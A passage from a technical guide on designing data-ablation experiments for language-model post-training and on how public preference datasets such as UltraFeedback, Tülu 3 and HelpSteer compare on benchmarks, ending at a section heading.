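|---|---|---|
| One at a time: a base mix, then the base plus each source | 9 | 720 |
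| Leave-one-out: the full mix, then the mix without each source | 9 | 720 |
| Fractional factorial: 16 carefully chosen combinations | 16 | 1,280 |
| Full factorial: every combination | 256 | 20,480 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use to cost Olmo 3, the full factorial would cost about $41,000 and leave-one-out $1,440. Both figures are based on every run taking as long as a run on the full mix. Smaller mixes train faster, so the full factorial might cost closer to half that. The figures exclude testing, which took 10% to 20% of development compute for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model.

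The cheap designs can't measure interactions, which occur when the value of one source depends on whether another is present. Write $y_{11}$ for the score with both sources, $y_{10}$ with only the first, $y_{01}$ with only the second and $y_{00}$ with neither. The interaction is

$$I = (y_{11} - y_{01}) - (y_{10} - y_{00})$$

or the value of the first source when the second is present, minus its value when the second is absent. In the earlier example of two overlapping maths sources, the score was 33 with neither and 40 with either or both, so the interaction is (40 − 40) − (40 − 33) = −7. Leave-one-out measures only the first bracket, and adding one source at a time measures only the second.

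Eight sources have 28 possible pairwise interactions, and a nine-run design can't estimate any of them. A developer who runs both nine-run designs, 18 runs in total, can see which sources change in value between a small mix and the full one. Such a change would show that an interaction exists, but not which other sources are responsible.

A fractional factorial design is a compromise from older experimental statistics. With 16 well-chosen combinations, each source is present in eight runs and absent from the other eight, and its individual effect can be separated from every pairwise interaction. The pairwise interactions fall into groups of four, and the effects within a group can't be separated from one another.

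This design also reduces the effect of random variation between runs. If repeat runs of the same mix vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, a leave-one-out estimate compares one run with one other, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about 1.4σ. The 16-run design compares the average of eight runs with the average of the other eight, so its standard error is 0.5σ. This makes it nearly three times as precise for less than twice the compute.

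Leave-one-out has another weakness, which is that every comparison uses the same baseline. If the full mix happens to get a lucky run, all eight sources look useful. The Tülu 3 team's SFT ablations show this on a small scale:

| SFT data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full mix | 60.1 |
| Without real users' chats | 58.9 |
| Without synthetic prompts for specific skills | 58.6 |
| Without maths data | 58.2 |
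| Without safety data | 58.0 |

The full mix's 60.1 was the best of five seeds, whose mean was 59.9, but the team reports only one score for each removal. The 0.2-point advantage is too small to matter here, because the smallest drop is 1.2, but it would matter if the sources differed by only a few tenths of a point. Repeating the baseline takes few extra runs and improves every comparison.

The average also doesn't show which skills got worse. Removing the safety data lowered the safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other skills about the same.

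### Why each arm needs its own settings

Training settings can interact with data just as two sources can. The most familiar example is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step. Lambert and colleagues tried several learning rates when training their 70-billion-parameter model with DPO on two preference mixes. Mix 1 combined four sources, and Mix 2 was the best mix they had found for that model size.

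| Learning rate | Mix 1 | Mix 2 | Better mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.74 | 71.14 | Mix 1, by 1.60 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.17 | 74.35 | Mix 2, by 3.18 |

A developer who fixed the learning rate at the higher value would have picked Mix 1, and one who fixed it at the lower value would have picked Mix 2. Both experiments would have looked well controlled. It is fairer to compare each mix at its own best learning rate, where Mix 2 scores 74.35 and Mix 1 scores 72.74.

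Mix size may explain the reversal. The released 70B mix has about 334,000 pairs, and Mix 1 was probably much smaller. A larger mix means more training steps in a single pass through the data, so smaller updates may suit it better.

The team tried four learning rates for Mix 1 but only two for Mix 2, and Mix 1 did best at the highest rate tried, so an even higher one might have improved it further. They also report no repeat DPO runs. Three SFT runs of the 70B model that differed only in seed had average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. If DPO runs vary as much, Mix 2's lead of 1.6 points could be luck. The table shows the risk of comparing mixes at fixed settings, but it is weak evidence about which mix is better.

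Whether a dataset seems useful can also depend on the training settings. In another experiment, the team started from a model that scored 55.7 and trained it on UltraFeedback with a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. The score fell to 46.8 with β at 2 and three passes through the data, but rose to 57.3 with β at 5 and a single pass. Someone who had tried only the first configuration might have concluded that UltraFeedback makes models worse.

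A fair search tries the same number of settings over the same range for every arm. In a leave-one-out study with nine mixes, trying three learning rates per mix would take 27 runs, and repeating each mix at its best rate with three new seeds would take another 27. Together these runs would use 4,320 GPU-hours, six times as many as the simple version but still about a fifth of the full factorial.

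Larger models make hyperparameter tuning harder. For the SFT stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues ran four learning rates in parallel on 256 GPUs each for 36 hours, or nearly 37,000 GPU-hours. For DPO they searched over learning rate and dataset size together, because stopping early mattered for performance. A developer can run searches like these for a final recipe, but hardly for every candidate dataset.

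### How large a difference has to be

Part of every score is luck in which questions the test contains. If a model would answer a fraction $p$ of all such questions correctly and the test has $n$ of them, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 questions and a score of 70%, the standard error is 2.0 points, so a 95% interval stretches about 4 points either way. The error is larger on smaller tests. One of the coding tests for Tülu 3 has 148 problems. Removing real users' chats from the SFT data lowered the score on it from 11.5 to 7.4, a drop of about a third, but a difference of only six solved problems (17 against 11). The standard error of that difference is about 3.4 points if the two scores are treated as independent.

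They aren't independent, because both models answered the same questions, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this. It ignores the questions on which the models agree and looks only at the rest. If the new model alone is right on $b$ questions and the old model alone on $c$, the difference in scores is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

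Suppose the old model gets 350 of 500 questions right and the new one 365, a gain of 3 points. An unpaired analysis gives a standard error of 2.9 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. But suppose the models disagree on only 45 questions, with the new one right on 30 and the old one on 15. The paired standard error is then 1.3 points, and the gain is more than twice that. Pairing suits ablations well because two models with the same starting point and mostly the same data tend to agree on most questions. It requires no extra training, only a record of each model's answer to each question.

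Scores also vary when the same model takes the same test again, since models usually choose their words with some randomness. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated 14 models three times each and averaged the standard deviations:

| Test | What it covers | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Very hard science questions | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended chat | 1.24 |
| IFEval | Precise instructions | 0.88 |
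| MATH | Competition maths | 0.25 |
| MMLU | Broad academic knowledge | 0.22 |

Random variation in the models' answers would make two equally good models differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time on GPQA, but almost never on MMLU. A developer can reduce this noise by averaging over several answers to each question, and the Olmo 3 team averages over 32 on one set of competition problems. Averaging does not reduce the noise that comes from which questions happen to be in the test.

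Noise also makes some decision rules too easy to pass. When choosing SFT data for their reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues found that nearly every dataset helped on at least one of nine tests, so they included part of each in the final mix. But a dataset with no effect, whose scores were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, would still appear to help on at least one of nine independent tests 99.8% of the time. Many of their gains were far too large to be chance, but one swap of code data raised GPQA by 2.0 points while lowering the overall average by 4.7.

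Training itself is a further source of variation, and more test questions can't reduce it. A paired comparison may prove that one trained model is better than another without proving that its recipe is better, because the next run of each recipe could come out the other way. If runs vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ and each recipe gets $k$ seeds, the standard error of the difference between the recipes is $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$. The repeated Tülu 3 SFT runs suggest that σ is about 0.13 points for the 8B model and 1.3 for the 70B model. A difference of about two standard errors would then be:

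| Seeds per recipe | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

These thresholds are rough because they rest on five runs at 8B and three at 70B, and repeats of the DPO stage may vary by a different amount. Still, they suggest that a single run can distinguish 8B recipes on an average of many tests, while a 2-point lead at 70B may be only run-to-run variation.

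Averages over many capability tests are steadier than single measures of behaviour. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 models with one billion parameters each. It attributed about 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse harmful requests to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. All three figures have wide uncertainty.

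### Why the best of many runs looks too good

Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good recipes. The top score will overstate that recipe's quality. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of 5 runs is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the true value, the best of 20 is 1.9 above, and the best of 50 is 2.2 above. With a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the winner of 20 identical recipes would on average appear 2.4 points better than it is.

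Choosing the best seed is sensible when the aim is to release a good model, because some of its higher score reflects a model that is actually better. The Tülu 3 team did this at both model sizes. Its released 70B SFT model scored 72.6, while the mean over three seeds was 71.5. In a comparison of recipes, the same choice is misleading unless both sides had the same number of attempts. A paper that compares the best of 30 runs of a new method with a single run of an old one gives the new method an unfair advantage.

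The remedy is to use the search only to find candidates, then rerun the winner with a new seed. The second score doesn't have this inflation because it wasn't used to pick the winner.

Less noisy benchmarks also make comparisons more reliable. For choosing pretraining data, Ettinger and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark. The signal was how far apart different models scored, and the noise was how much the score varied over the last 50 checkpoints of a single training run. They dropped a yes-or-no reading test because models switched between answering mostly yes and mostly no. They also replaced 1,000-question samples with full test sets where they could.

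### Confirming the result on unseen tests

Even a large, repeatable gain may be specific to the tests that guided the search. To check for this, Lambert and colleagues split their tests into a development set, which they used for every decision, and an unseen set, whose scores they didn't look at until the end.

IFEval checks whether a response follows instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs. It uses 25 types of constraint, and the team had generated synthetic training prompts for those same 25 types. Removing all the synthetic skill prompts from the SFT data lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6, but the score on a new test of 52 other constraints barely changed, going from 17.6 to 18.0. Judged by IFEval, the development test, this data was among the most valuable in the mix, but it didn't measurably improve the model's ability to follow other constraints.

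Most choices held up better. The full SFT mix had the highest average on both the development and unseen tests. But the team had no unseen safety test, so it couldn't check whether its safety data had the same problem.

If developers change a recipe because of its scores on an unseen test, that test becomes another development test, and they need a new unseen one.

Contamination, where test questions or close copies of them appear in the training data, is a related problem. It is especially harmful when comparing datasets because it can favour one of them. Suppose a model would score 40% on a maths test after training on either of two datasets, except that one contains 5% of the test's questions with their answers. If the model memorizes those, it scores 43%, and the contaminated dataset wins by 3 points even though the model has learned no more maths from it.

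Lambert and colleagues searched for overlaps in this way:

1. They compared the prompts in each training set with the questions in each test, looking for shared runs of eight tokens.
2. They counted a test question as leaked if shared runs with a single training prompt covered more than half of its tokens. In a question of 40 tokens, a shared passage of 24 would count and one of 16 would not.
3. They counted a training set as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test.
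4. They dropped every training set that overlapped with an unseen test. For development tests, they dropped the whole set if the model could do without it, and otherwise removed only the matching examples.

The search for shared eight-token runs removed 11.3% of one well-known maths dataset. It catches problems that differ only in their numbers but misses thorough paraphrases, which share few such runs with the original. The team also tried comparing texts by meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic. Ettinger and colleagues kept the eight-token search for Olmo 3 and added rules to ignore stock phrases and strings of maths symbols, which had caused false matches.

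Cleaning the post-training data isn't enough if the starting model's pretraining data included the test. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which rewards unrelated to correctness improved maths scores as much as correct rewards did, because the model's earlier training data had included the test. Someone running an ablation on such a model would wrongly conclude that correct rewards don't matter. Only developers who can search the pretraining data can rule this out, and most open models don't come with that data.

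### A well-controlled example

*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests preference data for training a model to summarize a patient's hospital stay without contradicting the records. For each prompt, the model wrote eight summaries, and a small verifier model compared every claim with the records. The researchers then paired a summary that had few apparent errors with one that had more, requiring both to make a similar number of claims because a summary can avoid errors just by leaving things out.

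To find out which parts of the method helped, they built four sets of pairs from the same 1,513 prompts and the same pool of summaries. They trained a model on each set with three seeds, for 12 models in all. The table shows the share of claims that contradicted the records, as measured by the verifier used to build the pairs and by GPT-4o, which was not used to build them.

| Training pairs | Original verifier | GPT-4o |
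|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Full method | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| Without limits on apparent errors | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| Without controls on length and repetition | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| Random pairs in a random direction | 10.3% | 10.2% |

The random pairs are a negative control, an arm that should show no benefit if the explanation is right. DPO might have improved the summaries just by training the model on more text of this kind. A coin toss decided which response in each random pair was labeled as chosen, so any improvement from these pairs can't come from the verifier. By GPT-4o's count, they still lowered errors by 1.4 points. That may be noise, since the three seeds had a standard deviation of 1.1, but if the full method had been compared only with the starting model, the method would have appeared to be responsible for a 4.2-point reduction.

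The second judge was equally important, because a model trained to score well on a verifier will do best on that verifier. The full method eliminated almost nine-tenths of the errors according to the original verifier, but about a third according to GPT-4o. The smaller figure is more believable.

Liu and colleagues also treated patients, rather than prompts, as the independent observations. Their 120 test prompts covered only 20 patients, and errors on prompts about the same patient tend to be correlated, so they averaged each patient's results before comparing the arms. By GPT-4o's count, the full method beat random pairs by 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 4.8.

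Finally, they fixed the prompts, seeds and analysis, then compared their main model with the starting model on 1,000 new patients. GPT-4o's error rate fell from 11.2% to 10.2%, a real gain but much smaller than the drop of more than 5 points on the original 20 patients.

All four arms used the same DPO settings, presumably those tuned for the full method, so the other arms might have done better with settings tuned for them. The two partial versions each removed several rules at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any single rule.

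### When a cheaper experiment can stand in

Many of these precautions take too much compute at full scale, so developers run most experiments with less compute. Training the 70B Tülu 3 model with DPO took 19 hours on 64 H100s, or 1,216 GPU-hours, about 15 times as many as the 8B model took. A leave-one-out study of eight sources would take almost 11,000 GPU-hours at that size.

Lambert and colleagues ran most of their preference mix ablations at 8B, and the results carried over only partly to 70B. The final 70B mix, which did best for the larger model, shares six sources with the final 8B mix. But it leaves out the 8B mix's 19,890 pairs on precise instructions and adds 82,783 pairs from real users' prompts.

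Experiments can also save compute by using a model that writes shorter outputs. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, so generating training data and running tests both take more compute. When Ettinger and colleagues chose preference prompts for their reasoning model, they started with experiments on a model that answers directly. They took the three best sets of prompts, generated new responses with reasoning, and chose among the three by training the reasoning model itself. This approach is sensible because the initial experiments only had to produce a shortlist. The risk is that the shortlist would miss a set of prompts that helps only when the model reasons at length.

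Very small models need a different measure of success as well, because they do no better than guessing on many tests. For their pretraining experiments, the Olmo 3 team measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, using bits per byte:

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{correct answer})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}$$

Lower scores are better. If a model gives a ten-byte answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, its score is 10 bits / 10 bytes = 1.0. If a change in the data raises the probability to 1 in 256, the score improves to 8/10 = 0.8. The model would probably still get the question wrong, so its accuracy would stay at zero despite the improvement.

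With this measure, the team could learn from models of only 30 million parameters. They trained about five models for each data source, each on a random mix of the sources, and fitted a formula that predicts each test score from the proportions. They then used the formula to search for the best mix. On-off designs only test whether to use a source, while this method also estimates how much of it to use. The method is harder to apply to preference data, where many prompts have no single correct answer whose probability could be measured.

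The most direct way to check a stand-in is to train a few mixes with both the stand-in and the full setup it replaces, then see whether the mixes rank in the same order. It helps to include a mix that did badly with the stand-in, because testing only the top few can't show whether a good mix was ranked too low. Three such runs at 70B would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

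## Which public preference datasets have performed best?

UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset of AI-labeled preference pairs, did best in the first broad comparison of public preference datasets. The Tülu 3 mix, which is over four times as large and shares many of its prompts, did best in the next one. Either is a sensible starting point for a general chat model. The results show less clearly that AI labels beat human labels, because most of the human datasets were smaller or older. Rankings also change with the tests and the starting model. Training on votes from one public website made a model much less safe.

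### Where the main datasets come from

| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | A few early language models | Paid annotators | about 170,000 |
| StackExchange | People answering questions online | Readers, by voting | 500,000 (a sample) |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 and 2024 | Pairs of anonymous models | Visitors, by voting | 20,465 and 34,269 |
| HelpSteer | Language models | Trained annotators | 9,270 |
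| Nectar | Many language models | GPT-4 | 180,099 |
| UltraFeedback | 17 language models | GPT-4 | 60,908 |
| Tülu 3 mix | Many models, including Tülu 3's own | Mostly GPT-4o | 272,898 |

The "HH" in HH-RLHF stands for "helpful" and "harmless". Anthropic's annotators compared replies on how well they answered the user and whether they avoided toxic or dangerous content.

Ivison and colleagues excluded ties and conversations of more than one turn from the Chatbot Arena counts. After the first turn, the conversations with the two models diverge, but the user still votes on them as a whole.

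HelpSteer's annotators score each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, rather than comparing responses directly. Ivison and colleagues turned these scores into preference pairs by averaging all of them except verbosity. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes the second edition, HelpSteer2, which has 10,679 prompts with two responses each and uses the same five scores.

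UltraFeedback started with about 64,000 prompts and four responses to each. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), its preference pairs usually match the top-scoring response with one chosen at random from the rest. Tülu 3 later formed its pairs in much the same way.

### The first broad comparison

Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had already been through SFT, on each of 14 datasets, counting UltraFeedback once for each of two scoring methods. They ran 11 benchmarks, grouped them into six categories and averaged the categories. The table shows the main results, including scores for three of the categories.

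| Preference data | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, per-aspect scores | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| Nectar | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
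| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

The biggest gains were in truthfulness and instruction following. UltraFeedback raised the truthfulness score by 12.7 points and the instruction-following score by 8.6 points. The truthfulness score is the share of answers that are both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common misconceptions. The instruction-following score combines IFEval with two versions of the chat test AlpacaEval.

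Preference training hardly changed factuality. The SFT model scored 55.4 on MMLU, the test of broad academic knowledge, and all 14 trained models scored between 54.7 and 55.7. Ivison and colleagues conclude that models mostly learn chat skills and style from these datasets, not new facts. This is consistent with the rise in truthfulness, because the pretraining data probably contains both popular myths and their corrections, and preference training can make a model more likely to give the correction.

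The two versions of UltraFeedback use the same prompts and responses but select the chosen response differently. The version that uses GPT-4's single overall score averaged 60.3, while the version that uses the mean of GPT-4's separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness averaged 61.0. I would want repeat runs before relying on this 0.7-point difference. HelpSteer also uses separate scores, and it matched HH-RLHF with one-seventeenth as many pairs.

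### Why Chatbot Arena votes made the model less safe

The two Chatbot Arena datasets lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and 58.1. No other dataset lowered it below 89. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic responses.

A milder explanation is that voters dislike refusals. Someone who asks for something harmful and gets one refusal and one answer will presumably vote for the answer, and DPO training on those votes then makes refusals less likely.

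The safety score can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it averages two tests. ToxiGen uses prompts designed to draw out toxic text about particular groups. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts that the model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer. A model that never refuses scores zero on XSTest, so it would average only 50 even with a perfect ToxiGen score. A sharp drop in refusals could therefore produce a score of 58.1 without any increase in toxic language.

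Only UltraFeedback produced better instruction following than the 2023 votes. Without safety in the average, the votes rank 4th among the 14 datasets instead of 13th. A developer who wants to use them for instruction following could remove the unsafe prompts or add safety pairs, then measure refusals again. The algorithm also matters, since PPO on the 2023 votes left safety at 79.4.

### The second comparison

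In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train eight open models with one to eight billion parameters on five datasets. They kept each model's training settings the same for every dataset and evaluated the models on 14 benchmarks.

Two of the five datasets, the ORPO mix and Code-Preference-Pairs, were not in the earlier comparison. The ORPO mix, named after a training algorithm, combines 44,218 high-scoring pairs from several public sources. Code-Preference-Pairs has about 55,000 pairs in which the chosen response is working code and the rejected one is the same code with bugs added. The other three datasets were UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and the Tülu 3 mix, labelled TuluDPO.

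The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B after SFT on the Tülu 3 data. Two of the 14 benchmarks test coding, so the table also gives the average of the other 12.

| Preference data | Llama, all 14 | Llama, without coding | Qwen, all 14 | Qwen, without coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.09 | 50.00 | 56.55 | 55.27 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 53.48 | 59.56 | 57.63 |
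| ORPO mix | 52.09 | 51.92 | 58.52 | 56.79 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 51.28 | 58.39 | 56.95 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 50.34 | 57.02 | 55.50 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 48.41 | 58.11 | 55.30 |

TuluDPO also ranked first among the five datasets on the other six models, with gains over SFT of 1.3 to 4.3 points. Second place on those six is unclear because the scores for UltraFeedback and the ORPO mix are swapped between the paper's summary table and its detailed tables.

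The code pairs improved coding but little else. On HumanEval, a test of short programs, they raised Llama's score from 57.9 to 70.7 and Qwen's from 72.7 to 84.5. But Llama's score on a set of school science questions fell from 55.0 to 45.1, while Qwen's other scores stayed about the same on average.

On both models, about a third of TuluDPO's lead over the ORPO mix comes from IFEval. TuluDPO raised Llama's IFEval score from 72.5 to 80.4, while the ORPO mix and UltraFeedback slightly lowered it. The Tülu 3 mix includes pairs made to teach models to follow precise instructions. Similar data at the SFT stage raised IFEval scores but did not help with other kinds of constraint, so this part of the lead may not carry over to ordinary use.

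### How much the settings favoured the winners

With the same settings, larger datasets got more training steps. Djuhera and colleagues trained these two models for one pass through each dataset in batches of 128 pairs, which is about 2,130 steps for TuluDPO, 345 for the ORPO mix and 83 for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 might have done better with several passes or a higher learning rate.

The settings for Llama and Qwen also came from Tülu 3, whose developers had tuned them for their own data. In the earlier comparison, Ivison and colleagues tried several settings in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and chose those from Zephyr, a model trained on UltraFeedback. In both studies, the best-performing dataset was one for which someone had already found good settings.

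This could easily change the order of datasets a point or less apart, but I doubt it explains the whole result. TuluDPO also won on six models that used settings from their own developers, and UltraFeedback's lead in the first study was large.

### Do AI labels really beat human labels?

Among the datasets they tested, Ivison and colleagues found that synthetic ones, which have AI-written responses and AI labels, generally did better than human or web data. It is much less clear that the AI labels were the reason.

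HelpSteer had only 9,270 pairs, so comparing it with the whole of UltraFeedback is unfair. Ivison and colleagues also trained on five parts of UltraFeedback with about 10,000 pairs each. These averaged between 57.3 and 58.6, compared with 58.0 for HelpSteer. Each part came from one source of prompts or one group of models, so a more varied random sample of 10,000 pairs might have done better. Still, HelpSteer's human labels look about as good as UltraFeedback's AI labels at similar sizes.

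Dataset size doesn't explain UltraFeedback's lead over HH-RLHF. When the researchers cut the larger datasets to UltraFeedback's size, HH-RLHF averaged 57.8, Nectar 58.4 and StackExchange 56.7, all well below UltraFeedback's 61.0. UltraFeedback also stayed first when they trained with PPO.

HH-RLHF differs from UltraFeedback in more than its labels. Its responses came from weaker models, and Wang and colleagues say its prompts were simple. UltraFeedback came a year and a half later, with more varied prompts and responses from models as strong as GPT-4. A fair test of the labels would have people and GPT-4 judge the same responses.

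The strength of the models that wrote the responses may matter less than expected. Three 10,000-pair subsets of UltraFeedback, with responses from only strong, only middling and only weak models, averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. If better responses were the main reason for UltraFeedback's success, the strong-model subset should have scored highest.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of human and AI preferences is a pair of AlpacaFarm datasets. The model trained on 9,686 human preferences averaged 56.2, slightly below the SFT model. The model trained on 19,465 GPT-4 preferences, about twice as many, averaged 56.9, only 0.7 points higher than the one trained on human preferences.

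### Whether the tests favoured AI labels

Several tests in the first comparison use language models as judges. AlpacaEval uses one to choose between responses, GPT-4 identified refusals in XSTest, and classifiers built from GPT models scored TruthfulQA answers. GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, so models trained on them may be rated higher by these judges than they would be by people.

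*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that language models and people had substantially different preferences among long responses with citations, and that superficial features such as length and the year of a citation could sway the models. Wang and colleagues report that RewardBench, a popular test of reward models, favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels because GPT-4 determined some of the test's correct answers.

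UltraFeedback also improved some results that don't depend on a judge. It raised the reasoning score, which a script computes by checking final answers against the correct ones, from 47.8 to 50.9. Shared preferences between the labeller and the judge therefore can't fully explain the gains.

Contamination is a more specific worry because UltraFeedback originally included 811 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Ivison and colleagues avoided this problem by using a version from which the data company Argilla had removed those prompts. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on just the 811 TruthfulQA pairs, and its truthfulness score was 55.7, slightly below the SFT model's 56.6. This is only weak evidence that contamination doesn't raise the score, because so few pairs can't change a model much. The StackExchange result is more reassuring, because that dataset has no obvious connection to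 the test and still raised the score to 67.4.

Djuhera and colleagues list TruthfulQA among UltraFeedback's sources and don't mention removing it. If its questions were still in the dataset, they didn't help much, because UltraFeedback raised the TruthfulQA score by only 3.4 points on Llama and 2.3 on Qwen.

More surprisingly, in the same study, Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only code, raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 9.3 points and Qwen's by 0.5. Evidently, this score can rise for reasons that have little to do with a model becoming more truthful.

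Truthfulness accounts for much of the apparent advantage of AI labels. If I leave it out of the first comparison's average, UltraFeedback's lead over HelpSteer shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.8, Nectar's lead over HelpSteer disappears, and HH-RLHF falls slightly below the SFT model.

### What newer human data adds

HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's large human-labelled dataset from 2025, is a better test of what human labels can do. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on several datasets, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model each time, and tested the reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which measure how often a model prefers the correct response.

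| Training data | Labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, all | Human | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer3, English only | Human | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages only | Human | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Human | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM | Human and AI | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork (2024) | Human and AI | 73.6 | 64.9 |

Both purely human datasets beat the two mixtures. The full HelpSteer3 dataset beats HelpSteer2, the best older dataset, by 1.2 points on RM-Bench and 0.3 on JudgeBench, a modest improvement for four times as much data. Wang and colleagues emphasize a lead of more than five points, but that compares HelpSteer2 with whichever part of HelpSteer3 did best on each test.

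The best reward model on RM-Bench was not the best one for training a language model. Wang and colleagues used three reward models to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, then tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judges responses to 500 difficult user prompts. Llama scored 62.4 before this training, 87.0 after training with the English reward model, 80.7 with an older reward model trained on HelpSteer2, and 69.8 with the one trained on other languages.

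Length may be part of the reason. When the wrong response was longer than the right one, the English reward model's accuracy fell by 24.8 points, compared with 6.4 for the other model. RM-Bench penalizes this preference for long answers, but a judge with the same preference would reward it.

HelpSteer3 also does reasonably well as DPO data. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on its single-turn conversations, and the models averaged about 51.3 and 56.6 on the 12 non-coding benchmarks, compared with 51.3 and 56.9 for UltraFeedback. The comparison is rough because HelpSteer3 had its own training settings, but it suggests that carefully collected human labels can match the best-known AI-labelled dataset, even on tests with no human judge.

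### What a developer should take from the rankings

The same data can have opposite effects on different starting models. UltraFeedback raised Qwen's IFEval score from 68.1 to 75.7 but lowered Llama's from 72.5 to 71.6. Qwen started lower and had more to gain, so a dataset that helps a weaker model may do little for one that already follows instructions well.

None of the 14 benchmarks in the second comparison tests safety. TuluDPO may be safe to train on, but its first place isn't evidence of that. These benchmarks alone would not have revealed the damage from the Chatbot Arena votes.

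A reasonable approach is to try TuluDPO, UltraFeedback and perhaps HelpSteer3 on the actual starting model, tuning the learning rate for each and testing for refusals and harmful output. OpenAI's terms may rule out UltraFeedback for a commercial product.

Newer work has also made better pairs from the same kinds of prompt. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 open models and used a reward model to predict which two would differ most in quality. An LLM judge then compared only those two. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from older ways of choosing pairs, including UltraFeedback's own, with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. UltraFeedback's prompts may therefore be worth keeping even if you replace all its responses.

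The old datasets are still widely used to test algorithms. *Ultra-DPO* (2026), for example, compares training methods on both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Its scores don't show which dataset is better, because the models trained on each started from different SFT data and were evaluated on different tests.

Developers can also combine datasets. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained reward models on 36,255 HelpSteer3 pairs, 8,000 code pairs, 9,371 safety pairs derived from HH-RLHF, and 12,000 of Tülu 3's pairs on precise instructions. A dataset that ranks badly on its own, as the code pairs did, can still cover a skill that the others don't.

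## Can preference data be judged and filtered before training?

A developer can find many bad preference pairs before training, but no low-compute measure reliably predicts which dataset will train the best model. The most dependable filter scores both responses in each pair with reward models, then drops the pairs whose scores contradict the label. In tests on five public datasets, this raised average scores by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Selecting pairs by how much the two responses differ gives conflicting results. A recent method rewrites weak prompts instead of dropping them, and it beat filtering in its developers' own tests.

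### Why score pairs at all

An ablation requires a training run for every candidate dataset, and it can only measure the effect of groups of preference pairs. Leaving out one pair at a time from the Tülu 3 mix would take 272,898 runs, and the effect of a single pair would be too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. A developer therefore needs a score for each pair to decide which ones to keep.

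Producing such scores with a reward model takes roughly a quarter of the compute of DPO training if the models are the same size. The reward model processes each response once, while DPO runs it through both the model being trained and the frozen reference model, then works backward to update the parameters. A large LLM judge can take more compute than training. A 70-billion-parameter judge does about twice as much arithmetic to read a token as DPO does to train an 8-billion-parameter model on it. Still, the developer has to produce the labels only once and can then try any number of filters on them.

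### Size, noise and contrast

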